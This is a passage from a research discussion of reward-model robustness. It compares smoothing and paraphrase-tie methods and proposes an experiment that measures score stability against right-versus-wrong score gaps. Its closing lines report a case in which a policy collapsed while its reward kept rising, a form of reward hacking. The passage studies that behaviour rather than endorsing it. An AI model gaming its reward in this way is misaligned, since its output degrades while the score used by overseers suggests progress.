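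In one comparison, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on a reconstruction of *reWordBench* and from 63.4% to 68.8% on Chat Hard. Stability and sensitivity can therefore improve together when the training data specify which differences matter. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling paraphrases as ties, and they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content.

None of these studies measures both failures while varying the strength of smoothing. Wu and colleagues varied $\alpha$, but plotted only the drop in accuracy under one harmless change. Srivastava and colleagues kept the weight of the tie loss at 1. Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on the policy, which does not correct the reward model's faults.

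The missing experiment would start with right and wrong answers in the same style, as in RM-Bench, and add a human-checked paraphrase of each. Researchers would use identical data to train one series of reward models with $\alpha$ ranging from 0 to 100 and a second with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the embeddings. For each model they would measure the average change in score under paraphrase and the average gap between right and wrong answers. They would divide both by the standard deviation of scores across unrelated answers to correct for scale.

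Suppose the change in score under paraphrase falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as smoothing increases. If the score gap between right and wrong answers stays near 1, the smoothing has reduced only noise. If that gap falls to 0.2, the penalty has shrunk both differences by the same factor.

The gap between two answers' scores is more informative here than accuracy, because a better answer that scores 4.48 against 4.47 for a worse one still counts as a success. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the training signal for a policy vanishes as the variation in reward among its answers shrinks, so a reward that ranks answers correctly by tiny margins may still train the policy very slowly.

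The researchers should also train a new policy on each frozen reward model and have people check the policy's answers for small errors. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but the policy trained on one collapsed while its reward kept rising.
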